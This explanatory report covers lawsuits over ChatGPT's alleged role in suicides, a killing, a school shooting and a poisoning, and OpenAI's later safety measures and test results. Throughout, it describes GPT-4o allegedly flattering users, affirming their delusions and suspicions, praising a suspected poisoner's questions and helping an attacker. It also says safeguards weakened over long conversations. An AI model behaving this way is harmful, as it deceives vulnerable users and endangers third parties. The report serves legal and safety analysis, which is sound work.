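OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Strict product liability applies to products, so if judges agree, plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence and their other claims. The families' lawyers respond that they are suing over deliberate design choices. In the petition that led to the coordinated California proceeding, they listed these choices as including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user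 emotions", persistent memory, and a humanlike manner.

Edelson PC applies two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the lawyers argue that nobody expects a helpful assistant to reinforce delusions about a real person. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which usually leads to an argument about safer alternatives. According to the complaint, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines included an instruction for the model to reject false premises, which the May 2024 rules dropped. The lawyers say OpenAI could have kept it and could also have made the model end conversations that showed paranoia or a fixation on someone.

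Askins's lawyers compare sycophancy to a dial that engineers can turn up or down. The withdrawal of the April 2025 update supports them by showing that OpenAI could change the model's behaviour within days. But the comparison understates the difficulty. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be less sycophantic, it accepted unsupported assumptions slightly more often. A rule against accepting false premises would also help more with an imaginary cure for sleep apnoea than with a husband's alleged secrecy, which the model cannot check.

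#### The First Amendment argument

Another company, Character Technologies, has made the free speech defence most clearly, in a suit brought by a mother after her 14-year-old son's death. Its lawyers compared the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to failed suits over music, films and video games, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). They argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech includes the public's right to receive what a chatbot writes. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

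That was an early ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida, and it does not bind courts in California. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. A reply such as "Your husband is hiding something" expresses an idea, but a tendency to endorse whatever a user suspects is a feature of the system that produced it. Plaintiffs therefore have both legal and scientific reasons to prove a pattern across many replies instead of relying on a few bad ones.

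### When another person chooses to attack

In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats showed that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". The company said he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). When the victim is someone else, the corresponding argument is that the attacker made a deliberate choice and is responsible for it.

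California courts first apply the substantial-factor test, which requires the defendant's conduct to have contributed more than trivially or remotely to the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it normally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. The defendant may then argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, which breaks the legal connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm. That argument generally fails if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that someone would take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act.

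Suppose a hotel leaves its room keys on an unattended desk and a thief uses one to rob a guest. The thief chose to steal, but hotels lock up keys to prevent theft, so his choice does not excuse the hotel. If he had instead used the key to scratch a rival's car in another town, the hotel would have a good defence.

Sycophancy could make the superseding-cause argument harder for OpenAI. If Soelberg killed his mother because he believed she was a threat, and ChatGPT had strengthened that belief, his decision was partly a result of the alleged defect. But the estate must first show what he would probably have believed and done without the chatbot, which is difficult because he was already unwell.

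In the Florida cases, the plaintiffs need to show that ChatGPT's answers changed the attack, perhaps its timing or the number of people hurt. Askins's lawyers claim that Ikner could not have carried it out without ChatGPT. The law does not require them to prove that much, and the claim is hard to believe because earlier school shooters acted without a chatbot. According to the lawyers, Ikner asked how to load and operate a shotgun shortly before the attack, but the shotgun failed to fire and he used a handgun. The shotgun advice therefore did not directly cause Askins's injuries, and the earlier answers about the handgun and the crowds matter more.

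A jury can also divide responsibility. In California negligence cases, a defendant generally pays only its share of losses such as pain and suffering, but may have to pay all the medical bills. If a jury awarded 1 million dollars for suffering and 100,000 dollars for medical bills, and put 80 per cent of the fault on the attacker and 20 per cent on OpenAI, the company would owe 200,000 dollars for the suffering and could owe the full 100,000 dollars for the medical bills.

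These plaintiffs do not have Gates's difficulty in proving the underlying act. Nobody disputes that Suzanne Adams died violently or that someone shot students in Florida, and Doe can point to written and recorded threats.

### Rulings so far and the coordinated proceeding

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve California cases against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. They include the Raine and Brooks suits and the Adams suit, listed under First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the bank opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The order paused the cases until a coordination judge took over.

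That judge is now Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group of suits had grown to 33, many of them over suicide or self-harm.

Gates's suit has not been confirmed as one of the 33. Tech Justice Law expected all four suits it filed on 14 October to join, and The San Francisco Focal reports that one of them, brought by the family of a Lebanese teenager, has done so. Gates has therefore probably joined or soon will. However, joining is not automatic. In February the court left out one case because it had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice.

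If Gates joins, his lawyers and the others could share evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o, and a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product would probably apply to his case too.

A second ruling came in a federal suit that Soelberg's own estate filed against OpenAI over his suicide. The defendants asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would settle every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state court may therefore consider whether the conversations contributed to a killing while the federal court considers whether the same conversations contributed to a suicide. Like the coordination order, the ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

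The ruling of most practical interest to Gates came in the Doe case. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) requested a restraining order and early access to evidence. Within days a San Francisco judge ruled that the man's account must stay blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. Gates may not be able to argue, as Doe did, that he is in immediate danger. But the court ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's conversations even though he was not a party to Doe's suit, and Cheryl Gates is likewise not a party to her husband's.

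## GPT-5 and the safeguards OpenAI added for long conversations

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, between the two dates of the alleged poisonings. Since then OpenAI has published test results for several newer models and described new ways of detecting dangerous users. If newer models handle the same situations much better, the weakness Gates alleges is not inherent in chatbots. But OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, and few involve a user who might harm someone else.

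### Sycophancy in GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts written to provoke them fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. The announcement does not say which model had the higher rate, but it was presumably GPT-4o, which the same passage compares with GPT-5. OpenAI reduced the rate by collecting examples that would normally lead to excessive agreement and training GPT-5 not to agree.

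Even at a rate of 6 per cent, 20 messages that invite sycophancy would produce about one sycophantic reply on average, compared with three at the old rate, and that reply would stay in the context window.

Results from independent tests are more mixed. In experiments by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted unsupported assumptions more often than GPT-4o. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra still often gave way to sustained argument. OpenAI's prompts may have measured open flattery better than quiet acceptance of a user's assumptions, and Gates's allegation is closer to the latter.

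OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. According to Futurism, OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic again after users objected to GPT-5's colder manner. A score from launch day may therefore not describe the model people used a few weeks later.

### The October 2025 tests

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and published the results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped with the update, for example by writing ideal replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. OpenAI also used automated graders to compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

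| Subject | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by experts | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

The expert comparison is more useful for the Gates case because it includes GPT-4o. But OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so a 39 per cent reduction could mean a drop from 50 bad replies in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. OpenAI also chose conversations likely to go wrong, so the scores do not describe ordinary use.

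The August version of GPT-5 scored 27 per cent, so GPT-5's arrival did not necessarily make ChatGPT safe. The police affidavit covers Cheryl Gates's alleged research up to 29 September, four days before the update. If GPT-5 wrote any of the replies in that period, it was the earlier, weaker version.

OpenAI had admitted in August that safeguards could weaken in long chats, so it built a set of long conversations from realistic scenarios, choosing those most likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in these conversations. The figure comes from its work on suicide and self-harm, and the accompanying chart covers requests for instructions. This is evidence that OpenAI could reduce the problem for one kind of danger, but a suicidal user often gives clearer signs than a user who describes herself as someone else's potential victim.

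The experts agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of their judgements. If half of all replies were good, random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, so the experts were only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. They would probably find it even harder to judge replies to a user who suspects a spouse. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal his thoughts. ChatGPT can safely deny that, but it has no way to check whether a husband is reading his wife's messages.

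### How the models scored on violence

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its report on the model's safety tests, compares the August and October versions on a set of hard conversations. The October update removed about 90 per cent of the failures in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, but only about 24 per cent of the failures in those involving violent wrongdoing.

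The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two other OpenAI models, also reports results for GPT-4o. On OpenAI's standard test of requests for disallowed content, GPT-4o had a safety score of 100 per cent for violent wrongdoing. On a newer test, built from conversations with many turns and closer to real use, it scored 63.3 per cent.

That gap fits Gates's claim that safeguards that work on a plain request can fail in a longer conversation. But the newer test also used less straightforward requests, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

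The next table combines these results with later ones from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4. Each figure is the share of replies on violent wrongdoing that did not violate OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.3% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 78.2% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 97.1% |

Part of the improvement may come from the type of model, because the last three are reasoning models and the first three answer without a long written analysis. OpenAI may also have changed the test between publications. Scores vary a little even for the same model. The GPT-5.1 system card gives the two GPT-5 versions 70.0 and 80.7 per cent for nonviolent wrongdoing, while the addendum gives them 72.0 and 80.0. Differences of a point or two are too small to matter, but the gap between GPT-4o and its successors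 is much larger.

OpenAI released o4-mini, a reasoning model, in April 2025. It scored 84.5 per cent on the test where GPT-4o scored 63.3, so Gates could argue that the company already had a safer model when the alleged conversations took place. OpenAI could respond that in Anthropic's tests from that summer, o4-mini helped simulated users with harmful plans about as readily as GPT-4o did.

In the replayed conversations studied by Moore, Mock and colleagues, GPT-5.4 helped users cause harm far less often than GPT-4o did. This is the best outside evidence of improvement, but the conversations involved delusions, and few of the users were planning an attack.

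### Safe completions

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models mainly to either comply with a request or refuse it, based on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this method with two requests for the same dangerous technical information. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more hostile. A claim of self-protection can have the same effect as neutral wording, because it makes the request look better without making the answer less dangerous.

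The researchers, who work at OpenAI, developed a method that judges the reply instead. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to consult a written safety policy and choose one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each reply according to this formula:

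reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wellbeing in another way. The table applies the formula to invented scores for four replies to a woman who asks about a poisonous plant because she fears her husband will use it on her.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
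| Gives everything a poisoner would need | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives some usable details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Explains the danger and how to get help | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

Because the reward multiplies the helpfulness score by the safety score, a response with a safety score of zero gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. When a reward adds two scores instead, a very high score for approval can compensate for a low score for quality.

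Under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The user's explicit intent also matters. A user who says she wants to hurt someone should get a refusal even if she asks only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

#### Results

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, gave safe replies to dual-use questions 9 percentage points more often than o3, which had the old training. The two models also differed in other ways, so the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The new method again improved safety on dual-use questions, but the model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests.

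People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the smaller models' replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the new method's replies safe, against 87 per cent of the old method's. They found the new method's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old method's in 30 per cent. The controlled test is therefore good evidence that safe completions make cautious replies more useful, but weaker evidence that they prevent many more dangerous replies. The test did not include GPT-4o.

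DIGIT describes a less favourable study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that GPT-5 often placed a warning beside the risky content. Such a reply fails as a safe completion because someone with bad intentions can ignore the warning and use the rest.

### Answering a question asked in self-protection

A good reply to the frightened woman would confirm that the plant is dangerous and explain which general symptoms need urgent treatment. It would tell her to contact a poison centre or emergency services if she feels ill, and to avoid food or drink she does not trust. It could suggest keeping anything suspicious for the police. It should also give her the number of a domestic violence service and remind her that her husband may be able to see her phone.

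The reply would leave out fatal amounts, preparation, ways to hide the taste, and anything about which tests might miss the poison. She needs none of this to stay safe, but it would be the most useful part of the answer to a poisoner, so ChatGPT could omit it without having to determine which of them was asking.

If she then asked whether an autopsy would detect the poison, ChatGPT could return to keeping her alive. It could tell her that doctors can look for a suspected poison in a living patient, especially if she tells them what she fears, and that she can tell the police or a friend today. It could say this without assuring her, as it allegedly assured Cheryl Gates, that she is asking "for exactly the right reason".

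Safe completions would do less to prevent the alleged validation of her beliefs. A reply such as "Your husband is clearly plotting against you" contains no instructions, so it could pass a policy on wrongdoing and score well for helpfulness. Preventing such replies requires a separate rule, and OpenAI's October 2025 update included training to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might relate to mental distress.

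Answers that are each safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Yuan and colleagues note that people who misuse chatbots often start with a reason that seems legitimate and move gradually from general discussion to specifics. Detecting this requires analyzing more than the latest question.

### How a longer history can help

Earlier messages can make a model less safe, as they did when Nicholls and colleagues gave GPT-4o a long transcript of a delusional conversation. But a long conversation can also reveal a user's intention when no single question would.

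Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about a poisonous plant wants to hurt somebody. Suppose these people are 50 times as likely as the others to ask how to hide a poison, and 20 times as likely to ask about detection after death. The first follow-up question alone would raise the probability of harmful intent from 0.01 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and the second alone would raise it to about 0.2 per cent. If the two questions are independent signs of intent, both together would raise it to about 9 per cent.

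OpenAI has added several ways of using such patterns. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that a system being tested chose the model for each message and could switch models mid-chat (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system probably came too late to affect many of Cheryl Gates's alleged conversations, but it is another reason to check which model wrote each reply from late September.

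In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which let ChatGPT consider warning signs from earlier chats. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier messages that suggest a serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, unlike its ordinary memory, which personalises replies. If a user described wanting revenge on Monday and asked about poison in a new chat on Thursday, a summary could help ChatGPT connect the two.

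The company tested these changes on invented high-risk cases. In long single chats, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm but only 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate chats with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the improvements were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI did not publish starting rates, so a 16 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 58 per cent, or from 80 to about 93.

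OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October 2026. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information the user could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The company planned to start introducing these measures within weeks.

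A system that reads a user's full history still relies on that user's account of events. If Cheryl Gates had spent months describing her husband as dangerous, that history might have made the system more likely to accept her protective reason. Reading the full history would have helped most if her earlier messages contained anger, plans or contradictions that did not fit her explanation.

### False alarms, privacy and real victims

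At a 9 per cent probability of harmful intent, ten of every eleven people with that pattern of questions are innocent. They might include novelists, worried parents and people whose partners really are threatening them. OpenAI accepts that catching a useful share of the real cases, which are rare, means tolerating some false alarms. A false alarm does an innocent person little harm if it only makes the answer slightly more cautious, but it could do a great deal if it leads to a visit from the police.

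People in abusive relationships are especially likely to look suspicious to an automated system. A woman whose husband beats her may write about him every night, ask what would happen if she fought back, and say she wishes he were dead. The system could mistake this for a fixation on harming him and end the chat when she most needs advice. If OpenAI then paused her account, she might also lose access to a record of what he had done. If police visited at the wrong moment, he could find out that she had been asking for help.

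Safety summaries can also carry mistakes from one chat to another. In OpenAI's evaluation, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary recorded a user's fear that her husband would poison her as a discussion of poisoning him, ChatGPT could treat a potential victim as a potential poisoner in later chats. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without summaries, but that result is weak evidence about the effects on the few people whose summaries are wrong.

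Detection also requires examining very private conversations. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see and requires confidentiality. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI has treated self-harm differently from threats to others, and in 2025 it chose not to refer self-harm cases automatically to the police out of respect for users' privacy.

### When OpenAI tells the police

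OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff review it in context. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or refer the case for fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not specified a target, method and time. Users can appeal a ban.

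OpenAI's criteria for alerting the police were stricter in the summer of 2025. After a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and that the company had banned it after a human review (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. Under its newer criteria, it would have told them. Sam Altman later apologised for the failure to alert the police, DW reported.

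The letter shows that OpenAI had automated detection of violent content and human review in place before 8 July 2025, when Cheryl Gates allegedly began asking about lethal drugs. Gates can ask whether those systems flagged her account, and why. But questions presented as self-protection probably would not have met OpenAI's standard at the time for telling the police. A ban might not have stopped her either, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

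OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not break the figure down by country or type of threat, report how many referrals led to charges, or compare the total with an earlier quarter. The total alone does not show whether two referrals a day is too many or too few. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including error rates.

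To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter in question began. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

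If that is true and OpenAI did the same in the Gates investigation, the police may have seen Cheryl Gates's questions but not ChatGPT's answers, which her husband's claims depend on.

### What newer models reveal about GPT-4o

Some of these results are direct evidence about GPT-4o, because OpenAI tested it alongside other models. Its 63.3 per cent score on violent wrongdoing and the experts' ratings of its replies to distressed users both support the allegation that its safeguards were weak. Results that compare only versions of GPT-5 cannot support that allegation, but they show that OpenAI could improve a model quickly once it had decided what to measure, within two months in the case of mental health.

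Better scores for newer models do not prove that an equally safe version of GPT-4o was practical in early 2025. The strongest evidence that the technology needed was nearly ready is that on 7 August OpenAI released a model trained with safe completions. But Yuan and colleagues found that the method seemed especially well suited to stronger models, so it might have worked less well in GPT-4o.

Testing a newer model also can't show what Cheryl Gates would have done with a better answer. Experts could give her messages to GPT-5.4 and get a careful warning each time, but she might have ignored such a warning, lied more convincingly or looked elsewhere.

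California law limits how Gates could use the improvements in court. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. The California Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. The dates also matter because GPT-5 came out between the two alleged poisonings.
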